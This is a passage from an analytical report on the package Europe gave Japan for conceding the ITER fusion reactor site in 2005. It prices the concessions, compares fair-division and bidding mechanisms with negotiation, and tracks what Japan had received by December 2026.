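Japan could also propose another project if it would speed up fusion energy and Europe agreed. By then, according to Terra Daily's *Japan Sets Concessions To Give Breakthrough Reactor Project To EU Report*, the business newspaper Nihon Keizai Shimbun expected the Japanese government to ask for an upgrade of an existing fusion centre and a new centre to design reactors. The Parties to the ITER Negotiations (2005) agreed in Moscow that members other than the two sponsors could take part in the projects' research.

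The Joint Paper gives the sum as ¥49 billion, or €339 million. The European Commission's 2006 proposal cites the Joint Paper but gives ¥46 billion for the same €339 million. The two figures imply exchange rates of 145 and 136 yen to the euro, respectively. The calculations below use ¥49 billion because both sides agreed to the text of the Joint Paper.

A footnote in the Joint Paper may matter more than this discrepancy. It ties the final amount to the non-host's currency, the yen, so Europe carried the exchange risk. If the euro fell to 100 yen, a contribution of ¥49 billion would cost Europe €490 million.

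Europe's last promise was to support Japan as the site of DEMO, the demonstration power plant that should follow ITER, but only if several countries built DEMO together. Physics Today left out this condition when it reported in August 2005 that the EU would endorse a future Japanese bid. The condition matters because a government that expects to profit from fusion may prefer to build its own demonstration plant.

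### A ledger for both sides

The ledger below uses the terms for six members, before India joined, and the original estimate of €4.57 billion for construction.

| Term | Europe | Japan | Can it be priced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of ITER | pays 50%, about €2,285 million | pays 10%, about €457 million | yes |
| Site preparation | pays all of it | pays nothing | yes |
| ITER's components | supplies 40% | supplies 20% | the contracts can, the benefit from them only roughly |
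| ITER's staff | fills 40% of posts | fills 20% of posts | the salaries can, the experience cannot |
| Joint projects in Japan | pays €339 million | pays €339 million | yes |
| Director-General | supports a Japanese candidate | proposes one | no |
| Headquarters functions | gives up some | hosts some | the cost of meetings only |
| Council votes | accepts a limit on its weight | gains influence, as do the other members | no |
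| DEMO | supports Japan's site, on one condition | may get the next reactor | only by guesswork |

Excluding site preparation, Europe pays about €2.6 billion and Japan about €0.8 billion. These totals are approximate because they combine ITER figures in 2000 prices with a Broader Approach figure in 2005 prices.

The component contracts are worth less to Japanese firms than their ¥57 billion price, because the firms have to deliver magnets or heating equipment in return. If they earn a profit of 10 percent, the transfer is worth ¥5.7 billion to them, plus the value of what they learn and any benefit to employment. Europe's loss is also smaller than the value of the contracts, unless the Japanese components cost more than European ones would have.

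Japan also gains less from the Broader Approach than the full budget of €678 million, because it must pay half of that itself to receive Europe's €339 million. If the projects are worth €500 million to Japan, its net gain is €161 million. If Japan would have built the same facilities anyway, it saves the full €339 million. This may have been true of the upgrade to its existing tokamak.

The contracts and Europe's share of the Broader Approach, the two items with a price in yen, add up to ¥106 billion. In June 2004 each candidate was offering about ¥100 billion extra to win the site. The total therefore hardly changed in the year before Japan conceded, but by then more than half of it was orders that would otherwise have gone to European industry.

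A rough calculation shows how little the promise on DEMO may have been worth. Suppose that hosting DEMO would bring Japan a benefit of €1 billion, that there was an even chance of an international project, and that European support would raise Japan's chance of winning it by a quarter. The promise is then worth

€1,000 million × 0.5 × 0.25 = €125 million.

If DEMO is 25 years away and the government discounts future benefits at 3 percent a year, the value falls to about €60 million. All these numbers are invented, but more optimistic ones would still give a modest sum. The promise also put very little burden on the European officials who made it, since their successors would have to keep it.

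Japan saved more by losing the site than through any of the concessions, because it avoided the host premium of about €1.8 billion. Compensation therefore had to cover only the value of hosting beyond that premium. This is probably one reason Europe could win Japan's agreement with €339 million and a transfer of work.

### Work, posts and facilities instead of cash

Economists would normally recommend cash, because the recipient government can spend it on whatever it values most. Suppose Europe spends €100 million on a facility that Japan values at €60 million. Both would be better off if Europe instead paid Japan €80 million.

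However, some concessions are worth more to the recipient than to the giver. If Japan values the Director-General's post at €80 million and Europe would pay only €20 million to keep it, giving Japan the post compensates it as much as an €80 million payment would, at a quarter of the cost to Europe. The Joint Paper also reduced the risk that Japan would get facilities it didn't want by letting it choose the projects.

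Governments also find contributions of equipment easier to defend at home than cash. The Commission said that most support for the Broader Approach would be goods and staff, and that each side would procure what it gave. Much of Europe's €339 million would therefore pay European laboratories and firms to build equipment for Japan. A research minister can take the money from a research budget and point to the contracts. Both would be much harder with a transfer to the Japanese treasury.

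The people who lose when a government gives up a site also care about the form of compensation. Cash paid to Japan's government might never have reached fusion researchers or Aomori prefecture, whereas a research centre gives such groups something they can keep. A cash payment of ¥49 billion would also be easy to compare unfavourably with a reactor costing ¥570 billion. Nobody can say exactly what a fifth of ITER's staff posts and the support for a Director-General are worth, so ministers on both sides have more room to present the deal as a success.

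The main weakness of such compensation is that it arrives slowly. Japan gave up its bid to host ITER at Rokkasho in June 2005, but Europe would deliver the promised compensation over a decade or more. If Europe fell behind, Japan could not reclaim the right to host.

The Broader Approach agreement that the Commission negotiated gave Japan some protection. During its first ten years, the agreement could end only if both sides agreed, the ITER treaty ended, or one side left ITER. Europe could therefore lawfully abandon the projects only with Japan's consent or by leaving ITER, which it had fought to host. The promises on the Director-General and DEMO had no comparable safeguard.

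### A sealed-bid procedure for two candidates

Europe and Japan negotiated their package, and nothing shows that the amounts were right. Mathematicians and economists have proposed procedures that calculate the payment from the candidates' own bids. The oldest comes from Bronisław Knaster, who worked on fair division in Poland during the Second World War with Hugo Steinhaus and Stefan Banach. MacTutor's *Knaster*, a page on a history of mathematics website, explains it with three children who inherit one car. Each child writes down what the car is worth to them, the highest bidder gets it, and the others receive money.

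The procedure works in the same way for two governments with an equal claim to a facility. Suppose one values hosting at €900 million and the other at €600 million, in each case compared with having the facility on the rival's site. Both submit these figures in sealed bids. The first government bids more, so it becomes the host, and the payment follows in three steps:

1. Each government is entitled to half of what it thinks hosting is worth, which is €450 million for the first and €300 million for the second.
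2. The host has received something worth €900 million to it, so it pays the excess of €450 million into a pool. The other government takes its €300 million out.
3. The two divide the remaining €150 million equally and get €75 million each.

The host has therefore paid €450 million and received €75 million back, a net payment of €375 million. The loser has received the same €375 million. Each ends up €75 million above the half share to which it felt entitled. If *h* is the higher bid and *l* the lower one, the general formula is

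payment = *h*/2 − (*h*/2 − *l*/2)/2 = (*h* + *l*)/4.

Samuelson (1980) showed that this is the only scheme to satisfy a number of plausible requirements of fairness. But it is fair only if the bids are honest, and the formula gives both sides a reason to lie. For every million by which the winner lowers its bid, it saves a quarter of a million, as long as it still wins. Suppose the first government learns that its rival will bid 600. It can then report 620 and pay

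(620 + 600)/4 = €305 million.

The first government has saved €70 million, and the loser gets barely more than its half share. The loser can also cheat, by overstating its bid. If it knows that the first government will honestly bid €900 million, it can claim that hosting is worth €880 million and collect €445 million.

The worst outcome occurs when both governments try this at once. The first bids €620 million, the second bids €880 million, and the second unexpectedly wins. It pays €375 million to host a facility that it values at only €600 million. The two governments then share a benefit of €600 million instead of €900 million, because the facility went to the one that values it less.

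Ignorance of the rival's value limits this sort of manipulation. Suppose each government believes only that the other's value lies somewhere between 0 and €1,200 million, with every figure equally likely. If both choose the bid that maximises their expected gain, a government with value *v* bids

200 + (2/3)*v*.

The first government would then bid 800 and the second 600. The first still hosts, and it pays €350 million, only a little less than under honest bidding. Governments that value hosting highly understate its value because they expect to pay, while those that value it less exaggerate because they expect to be paid, but the government that values it most still bids the most. Sealed bids would have worked best for ITER at the beginning, because by 2005, after more than a year of rival offers, each side had a good idea of how much the other might accept.

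### Letting every partner bid

Knaster's procedure includes only the candidates, but a member without a site of its own may still prefer one of the two, as the United States and South Korea preferred Rokkasho. David Pérez-Castrillo and David Wettstein designed the multibidding mechanism, in which all members bid. Their paper *Choosing Wisely* (2002) assumes that the participants know one another's preferences but the person running the procedure does not. Their later paper *In whose backyard?* (2006) gives the location of a nuclear reactor as an example of the decisions they had in mind.

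Each member submits one bid for every site, and its bids must add up to zero. A positive bid is what it would pay to have the facility there, and a negative one is the compensation it would want. The site with the highest total wins. Each member then pays its bid for that site, or is paid that amount if the bid was negative, and the members share any surplus equally. Each member also nominates one site, and the nominations are used only to break ties.

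The example below adds a third member, which has no site but would gain €180 million if the facility were at site B. Each member bids half the difference between its values for the two sites, which could be called a safe bid. Figures are in millions of euros.

| | Value of site A | Value of site B | Bid for A | Bid for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 900 | 0 | +450 | −450 | pays 430 |
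| Candidate B | 0 | 600 | −300 | +300 | receives 320 |
| Third member | 0 | 180 | −90 | +90 | receives 110 |
| Total | 900 | 780 | +60 | −60 | 0 |

Site A wins with a total of +60. Candidate A pays 450, the other two members receive 300 and 90, and each of the three then gets 20 from the surplus. The third member is compensated too because it preferred the losing site. If site B were worth 400 to that member, site B would win by 50 to −50. That would be the right result, since the three together would value it at 1,000. Knaster's procedure would still choose site A because it counts only the candidates' bids. Without the third member, the safe bids lead to the same payment of €375 million as honest bids under Knaster's rules.

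A safe bid guarantees a member at least the average of its values for the two sites, whatever the others do. Governments that knew each other's bids could do better. Candidate A, for example, could lower its bid from 450 to 391 and still win. As every member trims its bids, the totals for the two sites converge until they are equal, and the nominations decide between them.

Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein proved that the site with the highest total value wins in every equilibrium, that is, whenever no member could do better by changing only its own bid. Ehlers (2005), in a paper also called *Choosing Wisely*, showed that without the nominations an equilibrium exists only in special cases.

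The theory is much less clear about how much each member pays. According to *Smooth Multibidding Mechanisms* (Pérez-Castrillo and Quérou, 2011), almost any reasonable division of the gain can be an equilibrium, provided each member gets at least what it could expect if the members chose the site by lot. The mechanism therefore finds the best site but leaves the compensation, which matters most to the losing candidate, largely undetermined.

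Their own version has only one equilibrium outcome, which shares the gain equally. It does this by choosing the site partly at random. Each site gets a small fixed weight, and a site with a positive total gets that total as additional weight. With a fixed weight of 1 and the totals in the table, site A would win with a probability of 61/62, or about 98 percent, leaving a 2 percent chance of building a multibillion-euro reactor in the wrong country. Lowering the fixed weight can make that chance as small as desired, but a research minister would still have to explain the remaining risk.

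Pérez-Castrillo and Quérou apply the procedure to international research facilities. They note that ESFRI's 2006 list of 35 planned projects did not specify how countries should choose the locations, and they interpret a positive bid as an extra contribution beyond a country's ordinary share. On this interpretation, the host premium would be set by the bidding rather than fixed at 40 points beforehand.

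In *Multibidding Game under Uncertainty* (2004), Róbert Veszteg, who worked on his doctorate with Pérez-Castrillo, dropped the assumption that members know one another's values. He found that two members still choose the better of two projects if both face the same symmetric uncertainty. Larger groups can make mistakes, though these become rare when the group is very large. He also showed that nobody gains by staying out of the bidding, because a member that abstains is still bound by the decision and loses its share of the surplus.

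That last result does not apply well to ITER, because a government can refuse to join a research project and keep its money, whereas a town cannot escape the effects of a waste plant next door. The procedure cannot stop a government from leaving if it would rather do that than accept the chosen site.

### A laboratory test

Perez-Castrillo and Veszteg tested the mechanism on people in *Choosing a common project* (2007). Veszteg's thesis, *Auctions, Mechanisms and Uncertainty* (2004), describes the experiment in detail. Thirty-six people, mostly university students, took part in two Spanish cities, 20 in Castellón and 16 in Barcelona. In each round, participants learned how much each of two projects was worth to them. A computer drew these values at random between 0 and 300. Participants then entered their bids without knowing anyone else's values.

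Participants played 20 paid rounds in pairs and another 20 in larger groups, with three practice rounds before each set. The computer formed new groups every round, and participants were not told who was in theirs. They earned about €20 on average.

| | Pairs, Castellón | Pairs, Barcelona | Groups of ten, Castellón | Groups of eight, Barcelona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 200 | 160 | 40 | 40 |
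| Better project chosen | 72% | 81% | 58% | 70% |
| 90% confidence interval | 67–77% | 76–86% | 44–71% | 58–82% |
| Share of the possible value achieved | 91% | 96% | 94% | 95% |

In theory, the pairs should have chosen the better project every time, and simulations predicted that groups of more than five would choose the best one about 99 percent of the time. The participants did much worse in both cases. The mistakes look less serious in the bottom row, which compares the total value of the chosen projects with that of the best ones. The pairs tended to choose wrongly when the two projects were worth almost the same.

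The baseline for the percentages in the bottom row is a coin toss, which would have achieved about 82 percent of the possible value in pairs and about 90 percent in the larger groups, where the sums of many random values are usually close together. The pairs clearly did better than a coin toss. The groups of ten may have done no better, since the confidence interval for their choices includes 50 percent, but a moderate advantage would be hard to detect with only 40 decisions.

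The bids were more encouraging, because participants mostly based them on the difference between their two values, as the mechanism intends. More than half bid roughly as the theory predicts, and about a fifth bid similarly but more cautiously. Veszteg could not explain the behaviour of roughly another fifth. In Castellón, some participants made safe bids. The cautious bidders earned about as much as the others, so they had little reason to change.

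This is reasonable evidence that two parties can use the rules after a few minutes of instruction. It is weak evidence of how governments would use them, since governments would bid once, with billions at stake and advisers looking for weaknesses in the rules. The students also knew exactly what each project was worth to them because the computer gave them the values.

### Why governments negotiate packages

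No ministry has an exact figure for what hosting is worth, because much of the value is hard to express in money. Consultants for the French and Spanish governments could not even agree on how much construction costs differed between the two countries' sites. A formula that calculates payments to the nearest million would look more precise than the estimates it relies on.

A single bid also requires a single budget. The heir who wins the car may not have the cash to pay the others, a problem that MacTutor mentions but sets aside. This problem is serious for a host. Europe's offer combined EU and French money, and the procurement transfer required no new money. If Europe had needed to hand over €375 million at once, the European institutions and France would first have had to agree on who would pay it.

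Bids are also embarrassing. A candidate that demands €300 million for accepting the rival's site has named a sum for giving up its own region's hopes, and the figure would probably leak. Japan could discuss the role of a "non-host" without admitting that it expected to be one, but a demand for money in return for accepting Cadarache would have been hard to explain to people in Aomori.

Negotiators can also trade things that the bidding formulas leave out. A formula that deals only in money cannot reveal that Japan wants the Director-General's post more than Europe does. In principle, members could bid on complete packages, each a different combination of site, post and contracts. But even six items with two options each produce 64 packages, and every government would have to value all of them.

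Finally, this kind of procedure works only if the members accept the result. No authority in ITER could have enforced it, and a government that can go ahead without its rival, as Europe was threatening to do, has little reason to enter an auction it might lose.

These objections explain the preference for negotiation, but Europe and Japan needed eighteen months after the Reston meeting to reach a result, while a sealed bid takes an afternoon. They could have combined the two methods. *Price & Choose* (Echenique and Núñez, 2022) proposes a procedure in which one side attaches a price to each option and the other chooses an option and pays its price. The Joint Paper came fairly close to this, since it described both roles before Europe and Japan decided who would fill them.

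Suppose that Europe values the host's role at €900 million more than the non-host's, that Japan's figure is €600 million, and that Europe names the sum *p* that the host must pay the non-host. Japan then chooses its role. It prefers to host if

600 − *p* > *p*, that is, if *p* < 300.

If Europe knows this, it names a sum just above €300 million, Japan chooses not to host, and Europe keeps nearly €600 million of the benefit. If Europe knows nothing about Japan's value, it can protect itself by naming €450 million, which leaves it equally well off in either role. Japan again chooses not to host and receives €450 million. The side that names the price therefore keeps more of the benefit when it knows the other side's value. *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (2026) develops a variant in which the prices must add up to zero, as they do in this example, and compares how the two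 versions divide the gain.

Two candidates could use such a procedure for the last step only. They would first negotiate the posts, contracts and facilities that belong to each role, because a formula handles these badly. They would then settle the remaining difference in cash, through a price or a pair of sealed bids. In May 2005 that difference may have been small enough for both treasuries to accept the risk of settling it this way.

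## What Japan received after 2005

Taro Aso, Japan's foreign minister, and Hugh Richardson, the European Commission's ambassador in Tokyo, signed the *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the European Atomic Energy Community* on 5 February 2007. The Broader Approach had been a sum of money, and the agreement committed it to three projects: a tokamak called JT-60SA, a prototype accelerator for testing fusion materials, and a research centre. According to ITER's *Broader Approach agreement signed*, the tokamak would be in Naka, north-east of Tokyo, and the other two projects would be in Rokkasho. Aomori prefecture, which includes Rokkasho, therefore got two projects in place of the ITER reactor.

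### An agreement between equals

Europe and Japan are equal partners in the Broader Approach, unlike in ITER. Each appoints the same number of people to a Steering Committee, which decides by consensus, and the committee for each project works the same way. Japan thus gained a veto over the use of Europe's money, and Europe gained one over joint projects in Japan. Steering Committee meetings normally alternate between Europe and Japan, and the host delegation chairs them. The two sides have to settle disputes by negotiation, since the agreement provides for no court or arbitrator.

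As in ITER, the two sides agree beforehand on the value credited to each contribution. If one side runs into difficulty, it can propose to exchange tasks, as long as the project's total cost and the balance between the two contributions stay the same.

European components become Japanese property once the project leader and Japan's agency, now the National Institutes for Quantum Science and Technology (QST), accept them on site. However, Europe keeps ownership of the prototype accelerator's injector, radio-frequency power system and control system, and must ship them home when the machine is dismantled.

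The rules for JT-60SA strongly favour Japan, which owns the machine. Half of the experimental time goes to Japan's national programme and half to its joint programme with Europe. If the two sides split the joint half equally, Japan gets three quarters of the total, after paying for about half of the joint programme. In return, Japan provides the site, assembles the machine and runs it.

Euratom had made the promise, but six countries volunteered most of the money. De Lorenzi's *Broader Approach*, a set of slides on the Italian contribution, attributes 88 percent of Europe's part to Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland, and 12 percent to the Euratom budget. On a total of €339 million, that makes about €298 million from the six countries and €41 million from Euratom. Of the six, all but France were helping to pay for a site in another country.

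But they could spend much of this at home. Europe supplied JT-60SA's main magnet coils, its refrigeration plant, most of the vacuum container around the magnets and many of the power supplies, as well as the prototype accelerator. Italy's INFN built one of the accelerator's main sections, and a laboratory in Padua built the circuits that protect JT-60SA's magnets.

### JT-60SA, nine years late

JT-60SA replaces an older Japanese tokamak in the same hall and reuses some of its heating equipment. The agreement allowed ten years for the whole programme, including three for commissioning and operation, so the machine should have started around 2014. It produced its first plasma in October 2023.

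Part of the delay came early, when the partners had to redesign the machine to contain its cost. Construction cost roughly €560 million. Assembly finished in March 2020. A year later, during commissioning, the insulation failed at a joint of one of the large ring-shaped magnets. The resulting electric arc caused helium to leak into the vacuum around the coils. Engineers took about two years to repair the damage and reinforce similar joints.

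In a short, low-power run in 2023, the team controlled what QST's *Commencement of Integrated Commissioning of JT‑60SA For Plasma Heating Experiments* (2026) describes as the largest plasma in any machine with superconducting coils. The plasma current reached only about a fifth of the design value of 5.5 million amperes. QST's *JT-60SA計画とは* gives the eventual aims as 41 megawatts of heating and high-pressure plasmas that last about 100 seconds. The machine has yet to attempt either.

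The teams then switched it off for more upgrades and repairs. Between April 2024 and January 2026 they strengthened the insulation at 194 joints and connections, according to QST's *次の実験運転に向けて、超伝導コイルの継手部・接続部 計194箇所の絶縁強化完了！* (2026). Some were in 70-millimetre gaps that nobody could reach into by hand, so engineers devised special tools and opened new access routes. They also built two control coils, each 8 metres across, inside the vacuum vessel. QST and Mitsubishi Electric's *Completion of the Fast Plasma Positioning Control Coil for stable confinement* (2025) reports that they are accurate to within 2 millimetres.

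Commissioning resumed on 27 February 2026, starting with these coils because they work at room temperature. The teams would then pump out the air, cool the large magnets and feed them current. In June they started testing the safety interlocks between systems, as QST's *JT-60SA 統合リンケージ試験開始* (2026) reported. QST's *JT-６０SAの実験に向けて、増力作業の最終化を精力的に実施* (2026) gave December 2026 as the start of the next experiments, the first with substantial heating. They should last about six months, and the magnets are supposed to reach full current only towards the end.

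Fusion for Energy's *Europe and Japan restart JT-60SA* (2026) reports more than 150 proposals for experiments from scientists in Europe, Japan and the ITER Organization. European scientists also help direct the work. Jerónimo García, who had led the experiments for the European side, took over the whole project in February 2026, and the same source names one European and one Japanese scientist as the new experiment leaders.

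JT-60SA, a smaller tokamak, was meant to prepare for ITER, so its nine-year delay could have made it useless. But ITER was also delayed, which leaves JT-60SA several years to run before the larger reactor starts. A newer difficulty is that JT-60SA's wall has carbon-based armour, while ITER's will have tungsten, which behaves differently when hot plasma touches it. Fusion for Energy's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* mentions a first plan to convert JT-60SA to tungsten, but only for its fifth period of operation, and the second is due to start in December 2026. Much of what researchers learn from JT-60SA about heating and stability should still apply to ITER.

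### The prototype in Rokkasho and the facility in Granada

Designers of a fusion power plant need to know how long its walls would survive, because neutrons from fusion knock atoms in steel out of place. The International Fusion Materials Irradiation Facility (IFMIF) was meant to test this. Two accelerators would fire deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, at a stream of liquid lithium, which would give off neutrons like those from a fusion plasma. Each beam would carry 125 milliamperes at an energy of 40 million electronvolts. Within a volume of half a litre, the neutrons would displace each atom of a sample more than 20 times a year on average.

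The Broader Approach covered only the engineering design and a prototype of the first part of one accelerator. This work should have taken six years. The design was ready on time in 2013, but the prototype was late. In 2019 the prototype accelerated a beam at the full 125 milliamperes to 5 million electronvolts, though only in very short pulses. It still lacked the superconducting section that would raise the energy to 9 million electronvolts.

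Workers moved that section in March 2025 and then found another problem, a fault in the leads that feed current to its magnets. They installed the section in the beamline in October, and replacement leads arrived in December. Fusion for Energy expected to cool it for the first time by the end of 2026, thirteen years after the whole project was due to finish.

Nobody had built an accelerator with such an intense continuous beam before, so the six-year term was probably unrealistic from the start. Making decisions by consensus and using components from several countries may have slowed the work, but the technical problems seem enough to explain much of the delay.

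The full facility will not be in Japan. A reduced, single-accelerator version called DONES is under construction in Granada, in southern Spain. The ground-breaking ceremony took place in May 2025, and Spain and Japan signed an agreement on the project around the same time. Fusion for Energy is preparing to supply the injector, the radio-frequency power system and the superconducting section. Engineers from Rokkasho and Granada meet to pass on lessons from the prototype.

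The Joint Paper listed the facility's construction as a possible joint project, so in 2005 Japan could have hoped for more than it received. The 2007 agreement reduced this to a design that either side could use in its own programme, and Europe has used it. Japan keeps the prototype and the experience of running it, but the neutron source goes to Spain, which had lost to France in the contest to be Europe's candidate to host ITER.

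### The research centre

The International Fusion Energy Research Centre in Rokkasho has three parts. One is a computing centre, whose first supercomputer, Helios, came from Europe. Another coordinates research for DEMO, the planned demonstration plant. The third is supposed to let scientists in Japan take part in ITER's experiments remotely.

The DEMO group's work has been steady but unspectacular. In 2025 it completed a round of reports covering 2021 to March 2025 and began new joint tasks on the exhaust system and on the blanket, the layer around the plasma that would breed tritium fuel. It also finished irradiating beryllium materials with neutrons and is building a corrosion database. Results like these are useful to both sides whoever builds the next reactor, but two groups of laboratories could have produced them without a new centre.

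The remote centre cannot run experiments on ITER until ITER produces a plasma, so for now it can only prepare for them. The 2007 agreement foresaw tests on existing machines, including JT-60SA, but that tokamak was also late. The staff have worked on control software and network equipment, and in 2025 they extended the network from Rokkasho to Naka.

An independent assessment examined all three parts in 2025. The Steering Committee then asked the two agencies to propose long-term objectives during 2026. In their preparatory work, the agencies favour joint nuclear facilities for testing components such as the blanket, which would be a larger task than any the centre has now. This work also suggests that the original objectives no longer give the centre enough to do.

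### The declaration of 2020

By 2020 the projects had run longer than the ten years Europe and Japan had agreed on. In 2017 the tokamak was still being assembled and the accelerator was unfinished. The agreement remained in force, but since that year either side had been free to leave it with six months' notice.

On 2 March 2020 the European energy commissioner, Kadri Simson, and Japan's ambassador to the EU, Kazuo Kodama, signed a joint declaration reaffirming that both sides wanted to continue working together on fusion energy (Agence Europe, *EU and Japan reaffirm their commitment to work together on fusion energy*, 2020). A second phase of the Broader Approach started that April, with more emphasis on using and improving the facilities.

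The declaration was a political commitment and did not restore the old protection against withdrawal. Amending the agreement requires an exchange of diplomatic notes, but the Steering Committee can extend individual projects by itself. The committee has kept extending them, and the current arrangements for shared computing and the remote centre run until March 2027. JT-60SA had not yet produced a plasma when Simson called the collaboration "very successful".

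### Contracts from the European share

The promise of extra ITER work for Japanese industry is the easiest to check, because the partners count that work in ITER's accounting units. The Joint Paper set it at 302,100 units, but Fusion for Energy gives the obligation as about 227,650, a quarter less. The smaller figure is a tenth of the in-kind packages, while the original appears to be a tenth of the whole construction cost, including members' cash contributions. Based on the original construction cost estimate of €4.57 billion, the transfer fell from €457 million to about €344 million in 2000 prices.

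Europe pays QST in cash through Fusion for Energy, under the ITER Organization's supervision, and QST orders the components from Japanese companies. By the end of 2025 Europe had received credit for 209,122 units, or 92 percent of the total. That year it paid €15.0 million for 7,031 units, or about €2,130 each. At this price the whole transfer would be worth €485 million, and the remaining 18,530 units would cost about €40 million.

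Europe promised Japan a further €75 million, in February 2014 values, under a settlement signed in 2015. In 2025 it met €6.6 million of its additional contribution by offsetting that amount against work on one of the reactor's ports.

These figures measure what Europe paid to a Japanese agency, not how much Japanese firms earned or what they would have sold to ITER without the transfer. But Japan made nine of the nineteen large D-shaped magnet coils, including a spare, which is far more than a country paying a tenth of the cost would normally supply. One of them, built by Toshiba, became superconducting in a cold test at Cadarache in the spring of 2026, according to QST's *ダイバータ排気に使うクライオポンプの冷媒配管全600箇所の溶接接続完了* (2026).

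More recent orders have little to do with the 2005 site deal. Japan delivered its eight gyrotrons before any other member delivered theirs. ITER has since ordered another 20 from Japan, and QST has signed contracts with six Japanese companies to make them. Work gained through the deal may have helped Japanese firms win later orders, but gyrotrons had long been a Japanese speciality.

### Posts in Cadarache

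Japan was entitled to a fifth of ITER's staff posts, but Japanese employees have always made up less than a tenth of the staff, and in recent years only a few percent. Europeans hold well over half of the posts, although Europe had agreed to limit itself to 40 percent.

This could happen without Europe breaking its word, because an allotment only lets a country propose people, and someone still has to apply. A Japanese engineer who takes a post at Cadarache has to move a family across the world for a fixed-term contract and may damage a career at home, while a French engineer can take one without moving house. The concession seemed generous in 2005 on the assumption that one government could hand posts to another. Relocation money or a guaranteed job on return might have been worth more to Japan than the right to fill another hundred vacancies.

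The promise about the Director-General worked much better. The members chose Kaname Ikeda, a former Japanese ambassador, in November 2005. He led the project until July 2010, and Osamu Motojima, also from Japan, succeeded him and served until March 2015. Japanese directors thus held the post for more than nine years, which goes beyond support for a single candidate. Eisuke Tada, also Japanese, led ITER for a few months in 2022 after the death of its French director, Bernard Bigot.

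It is less clear how much influence this gave Japan. CORDIS's *ITER partners agree on management team* reported that the EU's nominee, the German accelerator physicist Norbert Holtkamp, would be principal deputy, with responsibility for construction. The project also suffered heavy delays under Ikeda and Motojima, and an external assessment in 2013 criticised the management and recommended an early change of director. The directors had no power over the members' own agencies and could do little about many of the causes, but Japan had to share the blame.

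The smallest promise concerned headquarters functions in Japan. The ITER Council held its second meeting in Aomori in June 2008 and has returned to Japan since, but it usually meets at Cadarache.

### Separate plans for a demonstration plant

Europe promised to support a Japanese site only for an international DEMO, and such a plant has become much less likely. In June 2025 the Japanese government revised its fusion strategy and now aims to demonstrate electricity generation in the 2030s. A science ministry task force held its first meeting on 9 November 2026 and will plan the necessary technology, including materials, fuel systems and remote maintenance, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *核融合の技術開発戦略づくり始まる* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International gives 2038 as the date for the planned Japanese prototype.

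Starlight Engine, a Japanese start-up working on a tokamak, also wants to generate electricity in the 2030s. It has recruited more than 50 partners, including Hitachi and Nippon Steel, according to News On Japan's *Starlight Engine Partners With Over 50 Companies to Realize Nuclear Fusion Power*.

Europe is moving in the same direction. In its strategy of 2 December 2026, the European Commission proposed a pilot plant that uses magnetic confinement, as ITER does, and expects interested member states to build and finance it. Because European governments would pay for the plant, it is very unlikely to be built in Aomori.

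Nobody has proposed the international plant that would oblige Europe to support Japan, so Europe has not broken its promise. But the promise has lost most of whatever value it had. In the earlier example, support for a Japanese site was worth €125 million before discounting, assuming an even chance of an international project. If that chance is now one in twenty, the same calculation gives €12.5 million.

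The negotiators in 2005 assumed that ITER would come first and that its members would then decide on the next step together. ITER will now reach full operation at about the time Japan and Europe each want a prototype power plant (DEMO) of their own, so neither can wait for ITER's results. Their laboratories still design parts of DEMO together in Rokkasho, but each side can use that work in its own competing reactor.

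### Scientific merit and politics

One can defend the Broader Approach as a sensible research programme that also ended a dispute. All six parties drew up the list of possible projects in January 2004, when either candidate host might still have received them, so they had little reason to include a useless one. Japan was already considering a superconducting successor to its old tokamak, and any fusion power plant needs materials that withstand neutrons.

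It is also fair to call the package a payment for a site. The ministers agreed on the amount before anyone had agreed on the projects in detail, and they split it equally, which was not scientifically necessary. Two of the projects went to Rokkasho, the village that had lost the reactor, although Japan's main fusion laboratory was in Naka. Materials testing did not need to be in Rokkasho, and computer simulation and remote experiments could have been almost anywhere.

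After 2017, Europe was free to leave and already had its reactor site, but it sent more equipment and staff. This is some evidence that it was not taking part only to meet a political obligation. However, abandoning a nearly finished tokamak would have been embarrassing, and Europe also needed Japan's goodwill in ITER.

JT-60SA has the strongest scientific case, since Japan wanted it anyway and scientists from both Japan and Europe now want to use it. Europe's use of the accelerator's results in Granada confirms that it is worthwhile too, but politics strongly influenced where it was built. The research centre has the weakest scientific case, mainly because its remote facility still has no reactor to observe. Nobody has compared the package with other ways of spending the same money on fusion, so its overall scientific return remains uncertain.

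For Japan as a losing candidate, the record by December 2026 was as follows.

| Promise of 2005 | Delivery by December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| €339 million from Europe for joint projects | three projects in operation or under test, with JT-60SA nine years late and the accelerator incomplete | good on the equipment, but mostly from Fusion for Energy and QST, which run the projects |
| ITER components worth an extra tenth | 92 percent credited by the end of 2025, on a total a quarter below the original figure; another €75 million promised in 2015 | strong for the payments in the accounts of Fusion for Energy, weak for the benefit to firms |
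| A fifth of ITER's staff | less than a tenth at all times, recently a few percent | clear from staff numbers; the reasons are less certain |
| Support for a Japanese Director-General | two directors in succession, from 2005 to 2015 | clear; CORDIS records the first appointment |
| Some headquarters functions | occasional Council meetings in Japan | clear, but of little value |
| Support for DEMO in Japan | not yet due, since no international plant is planned | the separate strategies of Japan and the European Commission |

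## Writing the host agreement

Japan received much of what Europe had promised it in 2005, but it could have done little if Europe had broken its word. ITER's members are similarly exposed to their host, because they have sent billions of euros' worth of magnets and other equipment to a site in France and could not realistically take it home. The host takes risks too, so a host agreement has to protect both sides.

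ITER's host agreement is spread over several texts. The main one is the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), which the seven members signed in Paris in November 2006. An annex covers site support, and a separate treaty covers immunities. Two further agreements contain the details, one with France on the headquarters and one with the host party on site services.

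### What the host supplies

The owners of a half-built reactor cannot threaten to move it, so a host could raise its price for water or waste disposal and they would have to pay. The annex guards against this by stating how much the host must supply. Europe must provide the land free of charge, an electricity connection that can deliver 500 megawatts in pulses and 120 megawatts continuously, and enough cooling water to remove 450 megawatts of heat on average. It must also set up an international school at its own expense. Other services, such as medical care, buses and the disposal of radioactive waste, are either free or charged at proven cost, so the host cannot profit from them.

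These duties follow the site requirements of 2000, which were written before all the bids, so the winner could hardly reinterpret them. But the new plan for the reactor adds heating systems and buildings, and the annex does not specify who pays if these additions raise the power needed above that of the original design.

### Immunity, staff and French law

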